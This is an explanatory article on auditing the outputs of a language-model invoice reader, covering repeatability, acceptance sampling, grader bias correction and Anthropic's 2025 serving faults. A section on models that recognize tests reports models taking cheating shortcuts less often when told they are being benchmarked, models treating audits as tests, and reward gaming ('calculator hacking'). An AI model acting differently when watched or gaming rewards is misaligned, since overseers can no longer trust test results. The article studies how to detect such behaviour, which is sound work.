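At a temperature of 0.2, four of the five models still wrote identical database queries every time, but answers about the filings matched in only 25% of runs for Mistral and 56% for Qwen. An invoice posting is short and has fixed fields, like a query, so it should vary less than the Feynman answers did, unless the model writes out long reasoning first.

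Thinking Machines Lab made a model with 235 billion parameters fully repeatable by changing only its arithmetic. Khatchadourian and Franco later concluded that inconsistency is a property of very large models and that models of 7 to 8 billion parameters suit regulated work. The evidence does not support this, both because of the earlier result and because their comparison cannot isolate the effect of size. The five models they studied came from different makers and did not all run on the same serving system.

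Sixteen runs is also a small sample. If all 16 match, the 95% confidence interval for the true match rate extends down to about 81%. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026), a follow-up, shows that if a system gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, three runs will all agree 73% of the time and eight runs 43% of the time. Three matching runs from a vendor are therefore very weak evidence that its system's output is reproducible.

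The larger gap is that the 2025 study rated the two small models fit for "all regulated tasks" because their outputs were consistent, although it measured, in its own words, "repeatability, not correctness". A model that writes the same wrong query 16 times would score 100% for consistency.

### Variation between runs and unevenness across inputs

The word "stochastic" covers two problems with language models. A model may read the same invoice differently from run to run, and it may read some invoices correctly and others incorrectly. Deterministic serving fixes only the differences between runs.

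Suppose two models each read the same 10,000 invoices. Model A has a 1% chance of misreading any invoice each time it runs. Model B is deterministic and always misreads the same 100. After one pass, each model has made about 100 errors, and the client cannot tell which model is which.

The two models differ when the service reads the batch three times and takes the majority answer. If model A's errors are independent, about 3 of the 10,000 invoices will still be wrong. Model B will still get 100 wrong, because its three readings of each invoice always agree. If the service instead makes model A's output reproducible by storing the seed for each invoice, model A will behave like model B, with roughly 100 errors that repeat on every run.

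Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses a standard statistical identity, the law of total variance, to separate the two problems in tests of models. Let $S$ be 1 if a reading is correct and 0 if it is wrong, let $x$ be the invoice, and let $\epsilon$ be the randomness within a run. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(S) = \mathrm{Var}_x\big(\mathrm{E}_\epsilon[S]\big) + \mathrm{E}_x\big(\mathrm{Var}_\epsilon[S]\big)$$

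The last term is the variation between runs on the same invoice, and the term before it is the variation in accuracy between invoices. The two terms add up to 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 for both models. All of this comes from variation between runs for model A and from differences between invoices for model B. Making a model deterministic sets the run-to-run term to zero but doesn't ensure that the other term is small.

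*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates consistency from robustness. It measures consistency by repeating a task unchanged, and robustness by making changes that should not matter, such as using a different date format. Its score for consistent outcomes is the average of $(2p-1)^2$ across tasks, where $p$ is the share of runs in which the model succeeds at a task. A task that the model always fails gets the maximum score of 1, the same as a task it always completes.

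Xin and colleagues compared standard and deterministic serving on 1,319 school mathematics problems. With standard serving, changing only the load altered the text of one model's answers on 790 problems and the final answer on 33. At three levels of load, 83, 80 and 79 answers were marked wrong. In SGLang's deterministic mode, the text never changed, and the same 84 answers were marked wrong at every level. Accuracy rose from about 94% to 96% on a corrected set of problems, so some of the reference answers were faulty. Repeating the prompts would not have revealed either the model's errors or the faulty reference answers.

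Greater repeatability can accompany lower accuracy. *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) tested two automated checks that decide whether a banking assistant may carry out an action. Each check judged 108 invented situations three times, and explicit rules determined the right verdict. One check repeated its verdicts 98.7% of the time but matched the rules in only 54.5% of cases. The other repeated its verdicts 93.1% of the time and matched the rules in 82.6% of cases. In a separate test, a small model had to compare two sets of accounts and escalate any difference of $10 or more. In one case the difference was $20, and the model did not escalate it in any of the three runs.

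Making the output reproducible therefore does not restore the test of one. Suppose a European supplier writes one thousand two hundred and fifty as "1.250", and a deterministic model posts $1.25. An auditor who reruns that invoice 1,000 times will get $1.25 every time, while one who happens to choose an invoice that says "1,250" may get the right amount every time. The auditor can infer little from either result about the next invoice. Even a second scan of the same page is a new input, because some of its pixels will differ.

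### Re-performance, regression tests and investigations

Repeatable output is still valuable to an auditor because it allows re-performance, the audit practice of independently carrying out a procedure again and comparing the results. If the bookkeeping service runs a deterministic model, an auditor can rerun 50 logged invoices on the same deployment and compare the answers character by character. Exact matches are strong evidence that the logged answers came from the stated setup and that nobody edited them afterwards. With standard serving, a mismatch might be due to either tampering or server load.

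Deterministic serving also makes regression tests much better at isolating the effects of a change. These tests rerun a fixed set of old cases after a change to see what else it affected. Suppose a service edits its prompt and 12 of 1,319 answers change. With standard serving, the edit may not be the cause, because load alone changed 33 answers in the experiment by Xin and colleagues. With deterministic serving and everything else held fixed, the edit caused all 12 changes. The service must still compare the new answers with the correct ones to learn whether the edit helped.

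An investigator can likewise reproduce a wrong posting and vary one thing at a time, such as the prompt or the resolution of the scan, until the error disappears. Repeatability can also expose false findings. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) describe a model-based tool they built for analyzing hazards. They disclose that an early result, a sudden jump in how many of their safety principles the tool covered, did not recur when they repeated the test with deterministic settings.

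A rerun has to keep more than the model unchanged. In his work on replaying financial agents, Khatchadourian lists the prompt, the program that interprets the answer, the tools and the data they return. If the invoice model looks up suppliers in the client's files, a rerun six months later will use a different list unless the service kept the old one.

Comparing only final answers can hide such differences. When Khatchadourian reran two recent models on financial cases, their decisions matched across runs 94% to 95% of the time, but the full sequence of lookups matched only 45% to 52%. In one case, a lookup found no history on one run and a record of 50 earlier cases on the other two, yet the decision was the same on all three.

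### Hashed logs

A service can also prove what its model produced without being able to produce it again. The fingerprints in an audit trail are usually hashes, short codes that a program computes from a file. With a modern method such as SHA-256, changing a single comma gives a different code, and finding two files with the same code is practically impossible. The service can log a hash of each scan, prompt and raw answer when the model runs. If a client later disputes a posting, the auditor recomputes the hash of the stored answer. A match shows that nobody has changed the answer since the service logged its hash, provided nobody could change the log.

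A hashed log works at any temperature and on any hardware, even after the vendor has retired the model and re-performance is no longer possible. It may be the only practical choice for a service that uses a hosted model.

The service must also keep the documents themselves, because nobody can recover a text from its hash. Tetteh and colleagues' tool stores only hashes by default, to limit how much sensitive data it holds. A hash is enough to confirm a text that someone else has kept, but an investigator who has only the hash of a disputed answer cannot learn what amount the model read.

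A hashed log is also only as reliable as the program that writes it. If an employee logs an invented answer, its hash will still match, whereas a rerun on a deterministic system would probably expose it. A log can also omit entries. Khatchadourian deleted the same tool calls from the records of repeated runs, and the damaged records still agreed completely with one another. Comparing them with a separate record, made as each call finished, revealed every deletion. The bookkeeping service can similarly compare its log with the numbered list of files it received.

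## Accepting a batch on the evidence of a sample

A log can prove what the model answered, but someone has to compare the postings with the invoices to learn how many are wrong. If each comparison takes a clerk two minutes, checking all 10,000 would take about 333 hours. The service can instead check a random sample and accept or reject the whole batch based on the result. Manufacturers have done this for about a century and call it acceptance sampling.

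### Lots, plans and risks

A lot is a batch that an inspector accepts or rejects as a whole, in this case the 10,000 postings. The inspector draws a random sample and counts the wrong items. The lot passes if the count is no higher than the acceptance number, which the parties fix in advance. Producer's risk is the chance that a good lot fails, and consumer's risk is the chance that a bad lot passes. A sampling plan's operating characteristic curve plots the chance of passing against the lot's true error rate, so it shows both risks.

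Harold Dodge and Harry Romig developed the method at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the 1920s. They chose sample sizes that minimized total inspection, counting the full check of every lot that failed. The US military issued its own sampling tables during the Second World War, and today's international standard, ISO 2859-1, derives from them.

A batch that passes under ISO 2859-1 with a limit of 1% may still have an error rate far above 1%. The limit is an error rate at which batches should usually pass. For a batch of 10,000, the standard's ordinary plan is to sample 200 items and accept the batch if no more than 5 are wrong, so a batch with 2% wrong postings would pass about 79% of the time. The standard suits a long series of batches from one producer, because inspectors switch to a stricter plan after repeated failures. A client who wants assurance about a single batch needs a plan that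 bad batches rarely pass.

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a share $p$ of the postings is wrong. A randomly chosen posting is right with probability $1-p$, and $n$ of them are all right with probability $(1-p)^n$. To keep the consumer's risk at 5%, the service needs

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

If a clerk checks 299 random postings and finds no errors, the service can claim with 95% confidence that at most 1% of the batch is wrong. A limit of 0.1% takes 2,995 error-free postings. As a shortcut, $n$ error-free postings support a limit of about $3/n$.

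The 95% describes the plan, under which a batch with more than 1% errors would pass less than 5% of the time. It is not the probability that this particular batch is good, which also depends on how often the service produces bad batches.

The formula gives a slightly larger sample than a finished batch needs, because a clerk who never picks the same invoice twice has fewer left to check after each pick. About 291 postings are enough to support the 1% limit, and about 2,380 to support 0.1%. These smaller samples are not enough if the claim is about invoices that have not arrived yet. A claim that every posting is right still requires checking nearly the whole batch. If exactly one of the 10,000 is wrong, a sample of $n$ has an $n$ in 10,000 chance of including it, so 95% confidence takes 9,500 checks.

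Other controls can reduce the sample size. If the three-way match has ruled out wrong amounts in the 7,000 invoices with orders, any wrong amounts must be among the other 3,000, where the 100 permitted errors would be a rate of 3.3%. A sample of 89 postings from that group with no wrong amounts would then be enough. Checking for account errors would still require a sample from the whole batch.

### Plans that allow some errors

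The zero-failure rule protects the client but puts the service at risk of having acceptable batches rejected. A batch with 50 wrong postings has half the errors the contract permits, yet it fails the 299-posting test about 78% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, the service would need an error rate of about 2 in 10,000.

A larger sample can allow a few errors and protect the client equally well. The table shows how often a batch with a given true error rate passes under each of four plans.

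| Sample | Errors allowed | 0.1% wrong | 0.2% wrong | 0.5% wrong | 1% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 74% | 55% | 22% | 5% |
| 473 | 1 | 92% | 76% | 32% | 5% |
| 913 | 4 | over 99% | 96% | 52% | 5% |
| 1,693 | 10 | over 99% | over 99% | 77% | 5% |

The plan with the smallest sample can require the most checks overall. If clerks check the rest of every batch that fails, and the true error rate is 0.2%, the 299-posting plan requires about 4,700 checks per batch on average. The 913-posting plan requires about 1,300, because it rarely rejects such a batch.

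The service has to choose its plan before it sees any results. Suppose it checks 299 postings, finds an error, extends the sample to 473 with one error allowed, and then to 628 with two allowed. Each plan has a consumer's risk of 5% on its own, but using them in succession gives a batch with 1% errors about a 9% chance of passing.

### Sequential tests

The statistician Abraham Wald devised a test that lets the inspector look at the results after every item. The inspector names a good error rate and a bad one, then keeps a running ratio, which is the probability of the results so far at the bad rate divided by their probability at the good rate. If the rates are 0.2% and 1%, each correct posting multiplies the ratio by 0.99/0.998, or about 0.992, and each wrong posting multiplies it by 5. With both risks set at 5%, the inspector accepts the batch when the ratio falls to 1/19 and rejects it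 when the ratio reaches 19.

Under these rules, a batch passes after 366 correct postings in a row. Each wrong posting adds 200 to the number of correct postings required, and the batch fails if two of its first 36 postings are wrong. If the true error rate is 0.2%, the test takes somewhat under 600 postings on average, compared with 913 for the fixed plan with similar risks. Most of this saving disappears when the true error rate is near 0.5%, because the results then favor neither of the two rates for long.

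Wald's test has fixed stopping points, but later statisticians developed tests that stay valid however often the client checks the results and whenever the client stops. These tests work like a series of bets. The client starts with $1 and bets that each posting is correct, at odds that are fair if exactly 1% of postings are wrong and unfavorable if more are. If the error rate is 1% or higher, the client has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning $1 into $20. A client who reaches $20 can therefore stop and claim, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 1%.

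One fair bet gains 0.8% of the stake on each correct posting and loses 80% on each wrong one. It reaches $20 after 373 correct postings in a row and can recover from an occasional error. Betting everything each time is equivalent to the zero-failure rule. The client gains about 1% per correct posting, reaches $20 after 299 in a row and loses everything at the first error. If no errors turn up, the first bet takes 74 more checks to reach $20.

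### Errors that come in groups

Errors on invoices often cluster. If a model misreads one invoice in a supplier's new layout, it will probably misread others in the same layout. Suppose a clerk saves time by choosing 30 suppliers and checking about 10 invoices from each. If $m$ is the number of invoices per supplier and $\rho$ is the correlation between errors on the same supplier's invoices, the usual correction for the effective sample size is

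$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho} = \frac{299}{1 + 9 \times 0.3} \approx 81$$

A sample worth 81 invoices supports an upper limit of about 3.6% on the error rate, even if the clerk finds no errors. To support a limit of 1%, the service would have to check about 1,100 invoices in such groups.

Drawing individual invoices at random from the whole batch avoids this problem for the finished batch, no matter how the errors cluster. The problem remains for a claim about next month, when new suppliers may send layouts that the model reads badly. The strength of that claim depends on the number of suppliers in the sample as well as the number of invoices.

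The same distinction arises when developers test models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions. In a February 2026 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues distinguish a model's accuracy on the benchmark's own questions from its generalized accuracy, which extends to similar questions outside the benchmark. They recommend generalized linear mixed models, a statistical method that can estimate how hard each question is and divide the variation in scores among its sources. An analyst could include differences between suppliers as one of these sources.

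According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST wrote the guidance in response to evaluations that rely on implicit assumptions, mix up different measures of performance or fail to quantify uncertainty adequately. A vendor that advertises 99% accuracy on a public set of invoices could be making all three mistakes. Even if the score is exact for that set, it doesn't give a client a margin of error for invoices from its own suppliers.

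### When the checker makes mistakes

The calculations so far also assume that the checker judges every posting correctly. If a clerk overlooks one error in ten, 299 checks that find no error support a limit of about 1.1% instead of 1%. The problem is much larger when the checker raises false alarms, as a second language model may. Such a model, often called a grader or judge, can check all 10,000 postings cheaply.

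A checker's sensitivity is the share of wrong postings that it flags, and its specificity is the share of correct postings that it passes. Suppose 1% of the postings are wrong and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%. The share it flags is

$$0.01 \times 0.90 + 0.99 \times 0.02 = 0.0288$$

The apparent error rate of 2.88% is nearly three times the true one. Of the 288 flagged postings, 90 are wrong and 198 are false alarms.

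The bias can also make a model look better than it is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a grader that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. The raw score from this grader is too high if the model's true accuracy is below 75%, and too low if it is above 75%.

Lee and colleagues correct the score with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. For the invoice batch it gives

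$$\text{error rate} = \frac{\text{share flagged} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1} = \frac{0.0288 - 0.02}{0.88} = 0.01$$

People have to estimate the sensitivity and specificity by checking some postings themselves and comparing their verdicts with the grader's. Lee and colleagues therefore derive a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in those two estimates. They also suggest starting with a small pilot, then using the remaining human checks on whichever kind of answer, correct or incorrect, contributes more to the uncertainty.

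When errors are rare, the corrected figure depends heavily on the specificity. With the same 2.88% of postings flagged, a specificity of 97.5% implies that 0.4% of the postings are wrong, and a specificity of 98.5% implies that 1.6% are. Suppose clerks check 3,000 random postings to calibrate the grader and find 30 errors. Lee and colleagues' variance formula would then give a corrected estimate for the batch of 1%, plus or minus about 0.7 percentage points. Using the clerks' 3,000 verdicts directly, without the grader, would give a margin of under 0.4 points. Lee and colleagues likewise found that their method is more precise than human checking only for some combinations of accuracy and grader quality.

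Prediction-powered inference is another way to combine human checks with the grader's verdicts. People check a random sample, and the analyst uses the average difference between their verdicts and the grader's to correct the grader's figure for the whole batch. If the grader flags 2.88% of all postings, but flags 29 in a sample of 1,000 where people find 10 errors, the estimated error rate is 2.88% minus 1.9 percentage points, or 0.98%. With this many false alarms, the basic method is less precise than the 1,000 human checks alone. A later version, PPI++, can give the grader less weight. In this example, its estimate would be roughly as precise as one from 1,300 human checks alone.

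Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan-Gladen correction because prediction-powered inference can be biased when the cases that people check differ from the rest, for example by coming from an easier month. This advantage depends on the grader's sensitivity and specificity staying the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) examines what happens when they change, for example when evaluators calibrate a grader on one model's outputs and then use it on another's. The correction divides the bias from any mismatch by the sensitivity plus the specificity minus 1. For the grader above, the divisor is 0.88, which makes the bias about 14% larger. If the sensitivity and specificity are both 65%, the divisor is 0.3 and the bias more than triples. The bookkeeping service would run this risk if it switched models and kept its grader's old calibration.

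At low error rates, a grader is more useful for finding errors than for counting them. If clerks review the 288 flagged postings, they can correct 90 of the 100 wrong ones and reduce the error rate to about 0.1%. Checking a sample of the other 9,712 postings by hand would then show whether the grader missed more errors than expected, which is a real possibility if the grader and the invoice reader tend to misread the same scans.

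### New invoices and updated models

A sample supports a claim about the work it came from. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) warned in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that test results predict how software will perform only if the test inputs are statistically representative of those it will meet in use. A program can be much more reliable at one site than at another. Conformal prediction uses labelled cases to set thresholds, which have the same limitation. In September 2026, OpenAI likewise added a statement to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that a lack of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

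Changes to the software raise a similar difficulty. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that even a repair can introduce a new fault, and that apparently the only way to gain confidence in the repaired program is to run it for a long time without a failure. An update to a hosted model may change far more than a repair does. After an update, the service should treat its earlier samples as evidence about a different system, which in the betting version of the test means that the client starts again from $1.

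Before switching versions, the service can run old invoices through the new model. OpenAI tried a similar method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The team took real ChatGPT conversations, removed everything after a user's message, and had a candidate model write the next reply. A grading model counted several kinds of misbehavior in the replies. After each release, the team compared the predicted rates with those in live use. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

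When the rate of a misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted the direction 84% of the time. In the categories where it could be compared with OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before, the method was right 92% of the time and the tests were right 54%.

The predicted rates were less reliable. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the rewards used in training, but the rate in live use was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. An invoice reader that uses few outside tools should be easier to simulate, but the service would still need a new sample after the switch.

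Williams and colleagues also found that misbehavior rates often varied more during one model's deployment than between models. The cause is uncertain, because the models' standing instructions were updated and users may also have changed what they asked. Either way, the error rate can change while the model stays the same, so the service should sample every month's batch, even when its vendor announces no changes.

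### Models that recognize a test

A sample can also mislead if the model works more carefully on the sampled items than on the rest. This could happen if the model recognizes that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz expects later Astra models to be aware of every evaluation unless OpenAI changes its approach.

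This awareness matters for sampling if it changes what the model does. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in a setting designed to tempt models to cheat. The model took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark. The line made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The author calls the work very tentative, but anyone who sampled only the runs with the added line would have underestimated Fable 5.2's shortcut rate by a factor of about five.

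Developers do not always measure this effect. Anthropic examined the internal activity of another model, Claude Mythos 5.2, during simulated audits. In 43% of the transcripts, its graders concluded that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the model's behavior changed, or in which direction. Without that estimate, nobody can correct the test results for the change in behavior.

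The service can avoid the problem in the invoice batch by letting the model finish all 10,000 postings before anyone draws the sample. The model then cannot process the sampled invoices more carefully than the rest, because nobody has chosen them yet. A test set of invented invoices lacks this protection, since its tidy layouts or unfamiliar company names may reveal that it is a test.

Replaying real work is nearly as good as sampling live work. According to Digital Today's *OpenAI unveils Deployment Simulation to predict AI risks ahead of GPT-5.6 launch*, GPT-5.2 recognized conventional evaluations as tests 99.72% of the time. It classified replayed conversations as tests 5.12% of the time, close to the 5.38% for live conversations.

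### Claims of extreme reliability

The sample size needed to support a limit on the error rate is inversely proportional to that limit. To support a limit of one wrong posting in a million, clerks would have to make about 3 million comparisons without finding an error. At two minutes per comparison, this would take 100,000 hours, or about 50 years of full-time work for one person.

In 1993, two papers made this argument about software whose failure can kill people. NASA's Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take about 114 years on average. To keep the producer's risk at 5% and the consumer's risk at 1%, testers would have to wait for three failures, which would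 take about 342 years.

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which combine test results with what an observer believed beforehand. They showed that if an observer starts with no knowledge of a program and sees it run for $t_0$ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another $t$ hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the observer should therefore give only even odds that the program will run another 1,000 hours without failing. Greater confidence requires strong prior evidence, and Littlewood and Strigini doubted that a developer's methods or past successes could provide enough.

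Combining several systems does not get around the limit, because proving that two invoice models rarely share an error would take a test about as large as the one the service was trying to avoid. If two models each misread 1% of invoices and their errors were independent, both would misread only one invoice in 10,000. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers wrote 27 versions of a conventional program. On a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one version fail is more likely to make another fail.

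Unlike flight software, an invoice model can work through old inputs much faster than new ones arrive. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that receives one input a month could meet even the one-in-a-billion requirement with 16 days of testing, if each test took a tenth of a second. They added that someone must also decide whether each output is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. Looking back at the problem after nearly 20 years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) noted in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that cheap computing had made very large tests feasible, and that a major remaining doubt was therefore whether the means of judging the results could be trusted.

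Suppose a model with an error rate of one in a million reads 3 million invoices, and a grader checking its work wrongly flags one correct posting in 10,000. The model would make about 3 errors, and the grader would raise about 300 false alarms. Clerks could review every flag in a day or two, but they would not see any error that the grader missed. To find out how often the grader misses errors, they would need a large collection of real misreadings, and a model this accurate produces very few.

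Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that their 1993 paper had set no fixed limit on what anyone can show about software, although later writers often credited it with one, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. Whether testing can support a claim depends on the claim itself, the level of confidence and the money available. Williams and colleagues, for instance, set out to detect any new kind of misbehavior that occurred in at least 0.003% of ChatGPT conversations. By the zero-failure rule, this takes about 100,000 conversations and a method that recognizes the misbehavior whenever it occurs.

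## Anthropic's serving faults of 2025: showing that the specified model ran

An error rate measured on one batch is weak evidence about the next if the model has changed in between, and a vendor can change a hosted model by accident. In August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's servers intermittently made its Claude models' answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains what went wrong and why the company took weeks to find out.

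### Three overlapping faults

Anthropic runs Claude on Nvidia's GPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs. Customers send requests through Anthropic's API (application programming interface) or through two cloud services, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. The faults affected different models on different dates.

| Fault | Dates | Models | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing to the wrong servers | August 5 to September 4 | Sonnet 4 | Worse answers to ordinary requests |
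| Misconfigured TPU servers | August 25 to September 2 | Sonnet 4; Opus 4 and 4.1 until August 28 | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and syntax errors in code |
| Compiler fault on TPUs | From August 25 or 26 until fixes on September 4 and 12 | Haiku 3.5, and possibly some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | The likeliest token sometimes missing from the choices |

The routing fault sent some requests to servers that Anthropic was preparing for a version of Sonnet 4 with a much longer context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. At first it affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing sent many more short requests to those servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour of August 31.

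The misrouting affected users unevenly, which the averages did not show. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first one, so some users got a long run of bad answers while others noticed nothing. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted during the period. On Bedrock, the misrouted share peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Vertex AI it stayed below 0.0004%. A bookkeeping service that sent 10,000 invoices through Vertex AI would probably have had none misrouted, compared with about 1,600 at the 16% rate.

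The compiler fault was the hardest to diagnose. Before drawing a token, the software keeps only the most probable ones, usually up to a combined probability of 99% or 99.9%. Anthropic's models computed these probabilities in a 16-bit number format, but the compiler, which translates the code into instructions for the chip, moved some of the operations to 32 bits. Two operations could then identify different tokens as the most probable, and the most probable token could be dropped from the list.

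Engineers had seen this happen at a temperature of zero in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August 2025 they rewrote the code to fix the mismatch and removed the workaround. The workaround had also been hiding a different problem: a fast, approximate method of finding the top tokens returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

On the smudged invoice, the model gave 84% to the digit 8, 11% to 3 and 4% to 6. If the 8 drops out, the software chooses from the remaining options, so the model writes 3 in about 73% of runs and 6 in the other 27%, and the resulting posting looks like any other. The same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next, and switching on debugging tools could change the result. Anthropic eventually replaced the approximate method with an exact one and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

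### Why the company's tests missed the faults

Anthropic normally checks a change with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements. Engineers also try the model by hand, and the company releases the change to a small group first. These checks did not reveal the drop in quality that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a wrong token in the middle of an answer may leave the benchmark score unchanged. Anthropic also concluded that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations.

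User complaints were a better signal, but they were confusing because each fault produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change.

Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows how hard it was to establish the extent of the damage even after engineers had found some of the causes. On September 9, Anthropic announced in the log that it had found and resolved two faults. Three days later, it added that one of them had also affected Opus 3.

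A wrong control total is much easier to notice than a serving fault, because the total has one correct value and a single comparison reveals any difference. A language model gives varying answers and makes some mistakes even when it is served correctly, so an investigator usually cannot tell from one bad answer whether the server was broken. The investigator has to show that bad answers have become more frequent, which takes many of them.

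Suppose the wrong servers misread 5% of invoices and the right ones misread 1%. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall error rate rises from 1% to 1.032%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, clerks would have to check about 600,000 postings. With 16% of requests misrouted, as at the peak, the error rate would be 1.64%, and clerks would need to check only about 1,800. A small fault can therefore go undetected for weeks, and people may notice it only when it grows.

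The stray characters were an exception, since Thai script does not belong in the posting of an English invoice. A simple program can check every output for it, and Anthropic added a test of this kind to its release process. The company also said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems. Tests on a separate, correctly configured server could not have caught the routing fault, because the fault was that requests were sent to the wrong server.

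### Comparing an endpoint with a reference model

Each of these faults made false the claim of faithful execution, which is that the specified model produced the answers with the specified settings and code. This claim is narrower than the claim that the answers are right. Deliberate changes can also make it false. A provider can save money by substituting a smaller model or by quantizing the model, which means storing or computing its numbers with fewer bits. Anthropic wrote that it never lowers quality because of demand, the time of day or server load, but its customers had no way to check this.

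Gao, Liang and Guestrin proposed a way to check some providers in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). The customer sends the same prompts to the provider's endpoint and to a trusted copy of the model, then runs a two-sample test, a statistical test of whether two sets of samples come from the same distribution. Their test uses a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy. If $x$ and $x'$ are answers from the trusted copy, $y$ and $y'$ are answers from the endpoint, and $k$ measures how similar two answers are, then

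$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathrm{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathrm{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathrm{E}[k(x,y)]$$

The discrepancy is zero if the two distributions are the same. For the smudged digit, $k$ is 1 when two readings match and 0 when they differ. Two readings from the trusted copy at a temperature of 1 match 72.7% of the time. If the endpoint secretly runs at a temperature of 2, two of its readings match 46.8% of the time, and a reading from the endpoint matches one from the trusted copy 56.3% of the time. The discrepancy is about 0.07, and the customer still needs enough samples to distinguish it from chance variation.

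With an average of 10 samples per prompt, the test had a median power of about 77%, so it caught a typical alteration about three times in four. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial endpoints that served four of Meta's Llama models. The outputs of 11 endpoints differed from those of the weights Meta had released. If all 31 had matched the released weights, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would have flagged one or two. However, a difference does not prove that an endpoint's answers are worse or that anyone meant to deceive.

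The method needs a trusted copy of the model, which customers can obtain for Llama but not for Claude. It also weakens quickly as the share of affected requests falls. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of requests goes to a different model, the squared discrepancy is $\varepsilon^2$ times its full size. At Anthropic's peak, when 16% of requests were affected, it would have been about a fortieth of its full size, and at 0.8% it would have been less than one part in 15,000.

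### Proving a random subset of queries

A provider that keeps its weights secret could instead prove that it used them. Cryptographers can produce such a proof without revealing the model, but existing systems require whole-number arithmetic, which is inefficient on modern GPUs. Sealed hardware is faster, but only some Nvidia chips support it for this work. In *IMMACULATE*, Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) reduce the computation by asking for proofs of only a few answers. They reason that a provider gains little from cheating on a handful of requests, so an audit can concentrate on cheating that affects at least 10% of them.

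The provider publishes a hash of the full-precision model that it says it serves, which commits it to that model without disclosing the weights. For every request, the server records the scores behind each token choice and returns a hash of that record with the answer. The auditor sends requests that look like any customer's. It identifies itself and demands a proof only after receiving an answer, when the provider can no longer treat that request differently.

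To make the proof, the provider reruns the committed model at full precision but forces it to output the original tokens, so that rounding differences cannot change the text. At each step, the program measures how far the original run's probabilities were from the full-precision ones. In the prototype, this happens inside a protected area of an ordinary processor, so the auditor can trust the distances without seeing the model.

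Rounding alone rarely produces a large total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. When Guo and colleagues ran Llama 3 70B in its normal 16-bit format, the distance exceeded 0.1 for only 0.017% of the choices. The share rose to 1.7% in an 8-bit format and to 11% when they substituted the much smaller 8B version. The audit therefore does not require bit-for-bit reproduction.

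A single answer is usually not enough to detect quantization. With thresholds meant to flag no more than one honest answer in 100,000, the audit flagged 1.3% to 10.3% of the 8-bit answers, depending on the model and type of question, and 42% to 99% of answers from substituted models.

An audit with a low detection rate can still catch a cheating provider if the auditor sends enough queries. Suppose the provider cheats on 10% of requests, and the audit detects 1% of the resulting answers and never raises a false alarm. Each audited query then has a 0.1% chance of exposing the provider. By the zero-failure rule, the auditor needs about 3,000 queries for a 95% chance of at least one detection, regardless of how many requests the provider serves.

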